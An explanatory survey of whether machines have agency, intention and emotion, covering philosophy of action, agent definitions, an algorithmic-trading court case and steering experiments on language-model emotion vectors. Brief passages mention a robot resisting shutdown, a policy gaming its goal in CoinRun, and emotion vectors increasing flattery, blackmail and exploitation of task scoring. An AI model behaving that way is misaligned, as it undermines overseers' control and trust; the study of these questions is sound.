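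Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to work out where the model and the goal were from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several steps long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. After the model had written out its reasoning, its activity held less information about the layout and more about the next move. Such a map could help explain mistakes, because a step in the wrong direction may be correct according to an inaccurate map. But the probes show only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the moves changed, as they did with the maze-solving network.

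Most of these methods require an experimenter who can rearrange the surroundings or examine the system's internal activity. A robot among unfamiliar systems can do neither, so it would have to detect other agents just by watching them. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes doing this with a policy that has already learned an unrelated task. If variations on that policy's behaviour predict how something in the environment moves, the detector classes that thing as an agent. The proposal is at an early stage. One risk is that a detector modelled on a racing drone might recognise other drones but miss a tumbling bacterium.

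## What would make a machine's response intentional?

Acting intentionally means acting for the sake of an outcome one expects, and a system can pursue a goal without doing this. A self-driving taxi that brakes because it has predicted a collision seems to come close to acting intentionally. How close depends on how the taxi chooses its actions and on what intention requires, which philosophers dispute.

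### Reasons, causes and plans

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shaped the modern debate with her 1950s book *Intention*. As Linne explains in *Intention and Reasons for Action*, Anscombe distinguished an intention for the future ("I am going to move the table") from an intentional action ("I am moving the table") and from the intention with which someone acts, such as moving the table to serve dinner on it.

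Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's own reason. A host who is asked why she is moving a table might answer, "To serve dinner on it." Someone who bumped the table with his hip would reject the question by saying that he hadn't noticed. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book of the same name, adds that the answers come in the reverse order to the reasoning behind the action. The host starts from dinner and works out that she has to move the table. If someone keeps asking her "Why?", her answers lead from moving the table back to dinner.

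Anscombe also compared a shopper who has a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. A thermostat has something like both lists. Its temperature reading changes to fit the room, and when the reading differs from the set point, the thermostat changes the room's temperature. Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves, but a thermostat has nothing like this knowledge, or like an answer to "Why?" A language model can always produce an answer to "Why?", so the answer alone is weak evidence that it acted for the reason it gave.

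In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for an action is also its cause. The reason consists of a desire, or some similar attitude, and a belief that the action would help to satisfy it. Suppose a man wants his room warmer and believes that shutting the window would help, but he shuts it only because of the noise. He had two reasons and acted on one. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only that one caused him to shut the window.

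The cause also has to work in the right way. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) retells an example from Davidson. A climber holding a companion on a rope wants to save himself and knows that he could do so by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the companion's fall, but he did not drop his companion intentionally. Similarly, if a driverless taxi's prediction of a collision overloaded its computer, and the fault triggered an emergency stop, the prediction would have caused the stop without being a reason for it.

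Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, opposed reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, an approach he called the "desire-belief model". He argued that an intention is more like a plan that a person has settled on. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train does not reconsider this every minute. The plan rules out a meeting at quarter past nine and leaves the person to work out how to get to the station. Davidson later accepted that intending is a state a person can be in before acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers have followed him, though some of Anscombe's admirers have recently resisted this view.

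Model predictive control makes a new plan at every step and never commits to one, which is almost the opposite of what Bratman described. A taxi's destination is more like an intention in his sense, since it persists throughout the trip, rules out some turns and requires a route, although the passenger, not the taxi, chose it.

### What a braking taxi intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define the intention with which an agent acts. An agent intended an outcome that its action caused if a different action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, under which, roughly, an agent intends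 an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

Consider a taxi that can either brake hard for a pedestrian or continue. Suppose its scoring rule takes off 1,000 points for a collision and 5 points for jolting the passenger. Braking prevents the collision but causes a jolt. To find out whether the taxi intends an outcome of braking, we give "continue" the same outcome for free and check whether

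score for braking ≤ score for continuing with that outcome guaranteed

| Outcome guaranteed | Score for braking | Score for continuing | Does the taxi intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −1,000 | |
| No collision | −5 | 0 | Yes |
| A jolt to the passenger | −5 | −1,005 | No |

If the pedestrian were going to be safe anyway, the taxi would do better to continue, so avoiding the collision was its reason for braking. If the passenger were going to get a jolt anyway, the taxi would still need to brake, so the jolt is a side effect, even though the taxi could predict it with certainty. Lawyers sometimes count such foreseen and nearly certain effects as "indirect" intent, which Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out.

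The taxi also intends the means it uses. If it were going to slow down by the same amount without braking, continuing would also score −5, so slowing down is part of what the taxi intends. By the same reasoning, a robot that can fetch coffee only by resisting being switched off intends to resist.

This result depends on modelling the slowing and the jolt separately. If the taxi's model had a single variable, "hard deceleration", for both, the taxi would intend the jolt as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a well-known thought experiment. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model separates the trolley hitting the man from his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a variable only for his death, she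 intends his death. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent". To determine what a taxi intends, we would have to find out which quantities its network represents separately.

Sometimes an agent has several reasons. Suppose there is also a red light, and running it loses 50 points. Continuing still scores −50 if only the collision is ruled out, and −1,000 if only the traffic offence is, so neither guarantee is enough. With both, continuing scores 0. Both definitions therefore require a set of outcomes that together remove the reason to act, with nothing unnecessary in it. Here the set contains the collision and the offence, but not the jolt.

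An agent can also fail to bring about what it intends. The Waymo taxi in Santa Monica braked but still hit the girl. It did not intend to hit her, as long as its scoring treated a faster collision as worse, because braking would then have been better than keeping going even if a collision had been guaranteed. Ward and colleagues likewise conclude that a robot surgeon does not intend its patient's death when he dies during an operation that was his only chance.

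These verdicts assume that the system has something like a scoring rule and a model of what its actions cause. Waymo has not published either. Swift's designers used a scoring rule in training, but the finished policy doesn't use one.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues give a second definition for systems whose inner workings are unknown. An observer guarantees the outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree for an ideal agent, which always adopts the best policy after any change and changes policy only when it has something to gain.

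They apply this definition to CoinRun, a video game in which a policy trained to get a coin often ran past it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, it still continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it went there. A policy trained with coins in many places changed its route, so on this definition it intended to get the coin.

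The thermostat meets the definition of intention too easily. If a second heater keeps the room at 20 °C, the thermostat never turns on its own heater. Its behaviour changes once the outcome is secure, so it seems to intend to keep the room warm. The thermostat's output changes while its rule stays the same, but this doesn't distinguish it from a frozen policy in CoinRun. Ward and colleagues admit that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent. The definition seems most useful for finding out which outcome a response serves, once there are other grounds for thinking that the system acts for reasons.

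They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They prompted it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana at the start, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple control shows that the model was not just reacting to any mention of fruit.

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Almost any added sentence can change a language model's reply,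 so one changed reply is weak evidence of intention without a comparison like the apple.

### Choosing an action for its predicted outcome

The philosopher Patrick Butlin counts some reinforcement learners as minimal agents, but thinks that acting for reasons requires more than minimal agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems which search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons.

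The drone that learned to swing wide before a gate shows why forward search might matter. It was a Q-learner, so it chose that move for its high estimated value, without predicting where the move would lead. A learner with a world model could instead predict that swinging wide would let it line up with the gate, and that lining up would let it fly through. If we asked "Why?" about each move, the answers would match the steps of the prediction that selected the move. We can give the same answers for the Q-learner, but they describe its training, not anything it represents when it acts.

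*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the ability to model what one's actions would lead to the essential property of agency, which would exclude the Q-learner altogether. Butlin's less demanding position seems better, because it allows simple creatures that pursue goals without looking ahead to count as agents.

One objection to Butlin is that even simple systems search forward. A controller that plans a room's heating does so, and few people would say it acts for reasons. Butlin could reply that his claim is about reinforcement learners, whereas somebody else supplied the controller's model and target. But his reason for the claim seems to apply to the controller too, since it also acts because of an outcome it has represented. A natural conclusion is that the controller acts for a reason in a very thin sense. Swift, despite its skill at flying, does not act for a reason even in this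 sense. The taxi may, if it compares the predicted outcomes of its own options.

A network may also have learned a world model that nobody designed. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that in some tasks a sufficiently adaptable system must have done so. They consider a system that makes good decisions after each of a large set of changes to its environment. They show that somebody who knew only the system's goal and those decisions could work out a causal model of the environment, including which things affect which and with what probabilities.

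A simplified example shows how the proof works. Suppose a program forecasts "rain" or "dry" and gets a point when it is right. Rain naturally falls on a proportion p of days, which we don't know. We now make it rain artificially on a randomly chosen proportion q of days, and the program adapts as well as possible. The total chance of rain becomes

q + (1 − q)p

The best forecast switches from "dry" to "rain" when this reaches 0.5. If we raise q gradually and the program switches at 0.375, then

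0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

p = 0.2

The point at which the program changed its forecast reveals the natural chance of rain. Other changes in its behaviour reveal causes. If somebody holds down the needle of a barometer, the program must stop relying on it to keep forecasting well, because the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. If the program's choices are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the model reconstructed from them is slightly wrong, and the error grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

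The theorems don't apply directly to the machines in the three running examples. They cover only tasks in which the system's decision leaves the environment unchanged, such as forecasting or sorting images, whereas heating, racing and driving all change what happens next. They also require good performance after a very wide range of changes, but a change in the lighting could make Swift crash. Even when the theorems do prove that a system has a model, they don't show that it searches through the model before acting. Adaptability is therefore good evidence that a system has something like accurate beliefs, but weaker evidence that it acts on a predicted outcome.

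### Could the machine have done otherwise?

The three conditions List gives for free will also matter to whether a machine's response is intentional. The first, intentional agency, is acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. The second, alternative possibilities, is having more than one course of action to choose from. The third, causal control, is that the system's beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

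For a mental state to causally control an action, List requires that the action would not have happened without that state, and that it would still have happened with the same state in other similar circumstances. A committee member who intends to vote "yes" raises her arm. She would not have raised it without that intention, and she would still have raised it if she had been sitting in a different chair. The exact pattern of her brain activity would probably have been different in the other chair, so her intention explains the action better than the pattern does.

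The thermostat's set point passes both parts of this test. In a room at 19 °C, the heater comes on if the set point is 20 °C but not if it is 15 °C. But List also asks whether the goal explains the action better than the mechanism does, and the thermostat's goal explains almost nothing that the rule for its switch doesn't.

Swift has a clearer candidate for a belief than for a desire. Its policy receives an estimate of where the next gate is, and the drone would fly somewhere else if that estimate changed. But nothing inside the network is known to represent the goal of flying "as fast as possible". When the Delft engineers wanted a more cautious drone, they loaded a different policy. There would be better evidence of a desire if researchers could redirect the drone by altering the network's activity, as researchers did with the maze-solving mouse.

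The school-bus fault is some evidence that the taxis' predictions control what they do. According to Waymo, the taxis' instructions had not changed, so a wrong prediction caused them to drive on instead of waiting for the bus. The wrong prediction explains the taxis' error in the same way that a false belief explains a person's mistake.

The condition about alternative possibilities is more controversial, because a frozen network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and so it may seem that the taxi could never have done anything else. List answers that choice belongs to the level at which we describe the system as an agent. When we ask why a car drove through a junction instead of stopping, we assume that stopping was an option, whatever was happening in its circuits. Many philosophers accept a similar argument for human beings, whose brains may also be deterministic.

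This answer works best for a system that evaluates several options before it picks one. The heating controller did this with four plans. The thermostat can turn the heater on or off, but it never compares the two options. Swift's policy goes directly from its inputs to a single command, though List allows "evaluating" options to be fast and instinctive, which might include Swift. The taxi probably satisfies all three conditions better than the other two machines, but we can't be sure without knowing whether it compares its own options.

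### Software agents that choose their own means

A thermostat has one switch, and Swift's policy can set only the drone's thrust and rotation. Software agents built on language models have much more freedom. Someone gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into steps, chooses which programs to use and changes its approach when a step fails.

In 2024 it was still reasonable to deny that language models were agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argued that an agent's actions and goals must depend partly on what it has learned and done as an individual. Unlike a cat deciding whether to push a glass off a table, a Mars rover does not decide whether to explore. They thought that the language models of the time did not meet this condition, and suggested combining a model with a memory of its own past and tools for acting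 on the world.

Developers have since built systems along these lines. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes one of them, Clawdbot, a personal assistant that was in use by early 2026. Clawdbot keeps a memory between sessions, reasons in several steps, uses software tools and starts its own subtasks.

These features make it much more plausible that the agent has two parts of intention than that a thermostat does. An agent that starts its own subtasks selects means to an end, and a stored plan could persist and constrain later choices, as Bratman's account requires. But a list of features does not show that the plan controls what the agent does. The agent might write down one plan and follow another, or drop the plan as soon as a new message arrives. Chiappetta and Mahari cite the product's website for their description and report no test of it.

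A better test would combine Bratman's idea with Ward and colleagues'. Suppose a tester asks an agent to arrange a meeting, and it starts writing to three colleagues. The tester could interrupt it with an unrelated request and check whether it returns to the task without a reminder. She could then have one of the colleagues arrange the meeting independently. If the agent notices this and stops writing to the others, that is good evidence that it was writing to them in order to arrange the meeting. If it continues, it may only have been following a familiar routine.

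Most of these systems choose how to act but not whether to act. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) observes that an outside trigger, such as a request or a schedule, typically starts them. Ferreira thinks the harder problem for an agent is judging when to act, ask a question or stay silent. Relying on outside triggers is an important limit on these systems' independence, but it doesn't show that they lack intentions, since an employee who does only what her manager asks still acts intentionally.

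Chiappetta and Mahari propose to measure such differences with a "Functional Intentionality Test". They do not claim that a high score shows consciousness or legal responsibility. The test is meant to indicate how much human oversight a system needs, and it scores behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- purpose (P), or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight (F), or anticipating later consequences
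- volition (V), or starting actions that nobody directly requested
- temporal commitment (T), or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence (C), or consistency between means and ends.

The overall score is the average:

(P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without being asked and keeps to its objectives from draft to draft. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3, and recommend that the lawyer approve its important clauses. They argue that developers can also lower a system's level, for example by shortening its memory, because memory, planning and access to tools are design choices.

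Breaking intention into parts is useful because a developer can then restrict the part that causes trouble. The average is less helpful because very different systems can get the same score. A system that scored 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight would get 3.0, the same as the contract assistant, but it would need quite different precautions because it would pursue its plans stubbornly without anticipating any consequences. The average is also sensitive to small disagreements between judges. One point less on one dimension would lower the contract assistant's score to 2.8 and move it down to level 2.

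Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal, not a validated benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that different judges would give the same system similar scores. They also warn that a system might behave in an organised way during an evaluation but not sustain it in real use. For now, the test is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measurement.

### Whose state of mind counts when programs make a contract?

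Courts sometimes have to decide cases before anyone has settled whether machines have intentions. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply a rule about what people know to contracts made by computer programs.

B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote the program in 2016. He included "deep prices", which were favourable enough to B2C2 to make a trade worthwhile even in very uncertain markets. The program later exchanged Bitcoin and Ether at unprecedented rates, and Quoine reversed the trades.

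Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, under which a contract may not stand if one side was mistaken about it and the other side knew, so the court had to decide what B2C2 "knew" when its program made the trades. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should be treated as knowing, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of the mistake. The trial court had considered only his state of mind when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who later learned of a problem and left the program running could not rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

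The court found that Boonen had no actual knowledge of a mistake, as the Asia Law Network reports. Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The result might have been different if Boonen had chosen the prices to exploit other people's mistakes, even though the program and its trades would have been the same.

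The majority looked to the programmer because a "deterministic" program, which always gives the same output for the same input, works within limits the programmer sets and generally does only what he programmed it to do (RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* summarises this part of the judgment). A frozen neural network can be deterministic too, but this reason is much weaker for it. Boonen wrote his prices into the program, but nobody wrote Swift's responses or decided that the CoinRun character should run past the coin.

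Chiappetta and Mahari worry that harm from such systems may leave no suitable defendant, because the developer lacked the required state of mind, the user was too far from the decision, and the system can't bear legal duties. The school-bus fault shows how this could happen. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that any engineer wanted the taxis to pass stopped buses. If the taxis themselves had intentions in Ward and colleagues' sense, they intended to get out of the bus's way, and breaking the law was a side effect.

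## Does agency need emotion?

Ward and colleagues, among others, have defined intention without mentioning feelings. But people and other animals rely heavily on emotion to decide what to do next. A machine without emotion needs another way to decide, or it will act badly.

### Emotion as an interruption

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time, whereas human thought always involves feelings and serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, agreed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that this was true of most existing programs. But he thought a program could have several motives and something that performed the function of emotion.

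Simon observed that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so their needs have to take turns. People can manage this without emotion in several ways. The simplest is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the person has finished with the current one. Needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, can have fixed slots instead. A single activity can also meet several requirements, as when a hungry person looks for food that is also cooked and legal to take.

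A queue fails when something can't wait. If a pedestrian hears a car skid behind her, she can't finish reading a message before she looks round. Simon argued that such a system needs a process that keeps checking for urgent conditions during its main activity and can interrupt that activity. He listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and memories or thoughts that make a person anxious. He identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion.

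For bodily needs, Simon described a drive that grows with the time since the person last met the need and interrupts once it crosses a threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner could work the same way. Suppose its battery lasts two hours, its dust bin takes ten hours to fill, and each interrupts the cleaning when it is 80% of the way to its limit. The battery will interrupt after 96 minutes and the bin after eight hours. The threshold must also leave enough time to deal with the need. At 96 minutes the robot has 24 minutes of power left, so if finding its dock might take half an hour, it should turn back sooner.

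Simon expected emotion to fade with practice. A novice cyclist keeps interrupting a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one can ride and talk at the same time. Emotion is therefore most useful in unfamiliar situations. Simon mostly set aside what emotions feel like and admitted that his theory probably did not cover some emotions, such as being moved by music.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

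The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that emotion also helps people choose between options. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, experience links an option to a bodily reaction. When people consider that option again, the reaction, or the brain's representation of it, marks the option as good or bad, sometimes without their awareness. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes his description of a negative marker as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as a "beacon of incentive".

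The hypothesis came from observing patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but they had weak emotional reactions and made poor decisions in everyday life. Damasio's group designed the Iowa gambling task to study this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each from one of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss. The player does not know the pattern or when the game will end.

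| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks, A and B, look better at first. According to the card-by-card schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the first eight cards from deck B win a player $800 and lose nothing, while the first eight from deck D win $400. The ninth card from deck B costs $1,250.

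In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. Healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and understood them by about card 80, but they reportedly began to prefer the good decks before they had even a hunch. The researchers also tracked slight sweating by measuring how well the players' skin conducted electricity. Healthy players began to sweat more ahead of risky choices before they could say that those choices were risky. The patients never developed this response, and even those who worked out which decks were bad kept choosing them.

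Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than the original, open-ended questions had revealed. They asked 20 students those same questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. It asked players to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one from then on. It also asked how much each deck paid, how often it lost and how large its average loss was. If a player answered $100, one card in ten and $1,250, the researchers could calculate the result she should expect from each card, in dollars:

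100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −25

At every check, starting after card 20, most players could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, and almost everyone who was choosing well could give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

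Maia and McClelland's result removes the main reason to think that an unconscious bodily signal guided the healthy players. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove conscious knowledge guided the players instead, because the players might have worked out their answers only when asked.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis had never depended on what players consciously knew. Its central claim is that people need emotion as well as knowledge to guide their behaviour. The patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them still seem to support this. Maia and McClelland had suggested instead that such patients find it hard to abandon a choice that used to pay. Fellows and Farah had earlier reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answered that abandoning a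 choice requires an emotional stop signal. That may be true, but if every signal to stop counts as emotional, it is hard to see what result could be evidence against the hypothesis.

The sweating is also hard to interpret. In the original game, the bad decks' results were both worse and more variable. Maia and McClelland describe a version in which the good decks were more variable, and players sweated more before choosing those. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success in the game, so sweating accounts for only about 5% of the variation in success. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports one experiment in which losses increased sweating and another in which gains did.

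Some researchers reject the bodily route altogether. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticises Damasio's example of a squirrel that sees a cat, is "jolted by the body state", and runs. The squirrel's brain must already have identified the cat as a threat to produce the jolt, so it is not obvious why the decision to run must wait for the jolt.

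Emotion could still be essential to human decisions in some other way. Inzlicht (2015) suggests that negative feeling is an integral part of cognitive control, which people use, for example, to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. But Bechara and colleagues point out that emotion can also do harm, and that their patients decide better than healthy people in certain tasks. Even if people can't control their behaviour without emotion, a system built differently might be able to.

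### Doing the same jobs by other means

A short program can play the Iowa game well without a body. It keeps an average result for each deck, tries all four for a while, and then mostly chooses the deck with the highest average. Over enough cards, the averages approach −$25 for decks A and B and +$25 for C and D. These averages work much like somatic markers, because each one links an option to the results of choosing it before. The value estimates used to train the drone to swing wide before a gate worked the same way.

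A small change makes the program play more like the patients. Suppose each new card corrects half of the error in the estimate, so that recent cards count much more than old ones. After eight wins, the estimate for deck B is about $100. The ninth card wins $100 and loses $1,250, which lowers the estimate to −$525. If the program tries the deck again and wins four times, the estimate rises to −$213, −$56, $22 and $61. That is higher than the estimate for C or D can ever be, because their cards pay at most $50.

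Bechara and colleagues report that the patients, too, leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner than healthy players do. They cite an analysis that found the patients' choices depended mainly on the most recent result. A single setting in the program produces this pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that an emotional signal is missing. The program shows that a system can solve the problem without emotion, but it doesn't show how people play the game.

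Machines also have interrupts. Auto GCAS, the system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, fits Simon's description closely, because it keeps checking the flight path while the pilot flies and takes over only in an emergency. A model predictive controller simulates plans and rejects those that break a limit, before anything has gone wrong. A rejected plan may be the closest equivalent to an anxious thought.

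Priorities are harder to get right. When two of the Waymo taxis' instructions about school buses conflicted, engineers had to specify which came first. A human driver's fear of hitting a child might have settled the conflict without a rule. Priorities that engineers set in advance can fail in situations they didn't consider, which is where Simon thought emotion was most useful. The drone Swift also had no internal state that made it more cautious when it was ahead. Engineers could fix this weakness without giving the drone feelings, by supplying information about its lead and rewarding it for winning.

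### When does a mechanism count as a functional emotion?

Not every interrupt is a functional emotion, or a desktop computer would have one whenever somebody pressed a key. One of Simon's examples of an existing interrupt was in EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorise nonsense syllables. EPAM could stop what it was learning to attend to a new syllable when one appeared, but it would be an exaggeration to call this surprise.

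Fear does more than interrupt. After seeing a snake, a walker may stay alert for the next half hour, walk more slowly and jump at a stick. It is therefore reasonable to require that a functional emotion be an internal state that changes many processes at once and outlasts the event that caused it. Auto GCAS fails this standard because it has only one response and then goes back to checking as before. A robot that slipped on a wet floor would come closer to meeting it if, for several minutes afterward, it drove more slowly, left more room around people and checked its wheels more often. An engineer could build that robot without knowing whether it would feel anything.

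### Machines with something at stake

Some theorists would object that such a robot has nothing to lose. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are, and asked what would make a machine care about what it does. In their view, an animal's feelings express how well it is maintaining homeostasis, the process that keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within limits it can survive. They proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots would have to protect their own bodies and could evaluate events by their effects on them. They thought such machines might have an equivalent of feelings.

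Defenders of the enactive view think that minds arise from the activity by which living things sustain themselves, and they argue that only a system that can perish has concerns of its own. A similar idea underlies the self-maintenance condition for minimal agency. On the enactive view, damage sensors would not give a robot such concerns, because a broken robot can sit in a cupboard until someone repairs it.

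But a being might have concerns even if it could not die. A novelist who became immortal might still want to finish her book. An enactive philosopher could answer that the novelist acquired her concerns while she was mortal, but would then have to explain why they remain once nothing threatens her.

A system can steer towards an outcome that does not matter to it, even if the enactive view is right about what it takes for an outcome to matter. An insulin controller brings its wearer's glucose back into range, though it gains nothing when her glucose is normal and loses nothing if she faints. A vulnerable body might help a machine cope with kinds of damage its designers did not foresee, and engineers could test this. Such a body could also give the machine a reason to resist being switched off.

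### Tegmark's heat-seeking missile

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar distinction in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He points out that a pilot chased by a heat-seeking missile would not be reassured by the thought that machines can't have goals. If the pilot turns left, the missile turns left too, whether or not it feels anything.

The example shows that something that feels nothing can still pursue a goal, and so can still be dangerous. We can still infer from the missile's lack of feeling that it doesn't care whether it hits. Nor does the example show that the missile acts for a reason, because simple feedback can steer a missile that never compares possible outcomes. Someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance can accept everything Tegmark says and still deny that the missile is an agent, particularly since it destroys itself when it succeeds.

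A pilot can sometimes escape a heat-seeking missile by releasing flares, which the missile follows instead of the aircraft. "Reach the source of heat" then describes the missile's goal better than "hit the aircraft". Knowing which goal the missile has is much more useful to the pilot than knowing whether it has feelings.

### Emotion-like representations in language models

There is little reason to look for emotions inside a missile, but there is more reason to look inside a language model, because it learns from text written by people who have emotions. Representing a customer's frustration helps the model predict what the customer will write next.

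Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The result was a "vector" for each emotion, a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity.

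The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In one test, a user mentions having taken Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, the vectors' activity changed too.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They offered it pairs drawn from 64 activities and summarised its choices as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Next, they "steered" the model by adding an emotion vector to its internal activity while it processed half of the activities. The vector for "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the one for "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been equally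 popular, the model would now choose the one steered with "blissful" in this proportion of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) = 0.77

With "hostile", the proportion would be about 0.15. Across the 35 vectors the researchers tried, the effect of steering with each vector closely matched its earlier correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85).

This is much better evidence than correlation alone. These were only stated preferences between descriptions of activities, but Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail or exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

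Studies of other models have found similar representations, but the evidence that these have any effect varies. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a program may read an emotion accurately from a model's activity even if changing that activity would not change the emotion in its text. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) did change the emotion of text that models rewrote, with an average shift of about 50% in Hindi, the language with the weakest result, and over 80% for German theatre texts. But a model can write an angry speech for a character without becoming more hostile in its other choices, so a change in tone is weaker evidence of a functional emotion than a change in preferences.

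*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) examined nine smaller models from five families. Steering the models with emotion vectors changed their behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It also had unexpected effects, such as making Qwen, a multilingual model, produce Chinese text, so the vectors may alter more than emotion.

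Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions". The vectors meet the first part of the standard suggested above, since one pattern of activity can affect several kinds of behaviour. They meet the second part less well, because they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, and that emotion may belong to the user or to a character in a story. The researchers found no lasting activity equivalent to a mood of the assistant's own, though the model can use earlier text to keep track of one.

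These experiments don't settle whether a language model feels anything. A model that learned to predict human writing would probably represent emotions whether or not it had any. Steering shows that the representations influence behaviour, but an unfelt state can do that too. Researchers redirected the mouse in the maze by altering its network's activity, and explaining that result doesn't require the network to have felt hungry. The model's own statements are poor evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from people and was then trained in how an assistant should talk.

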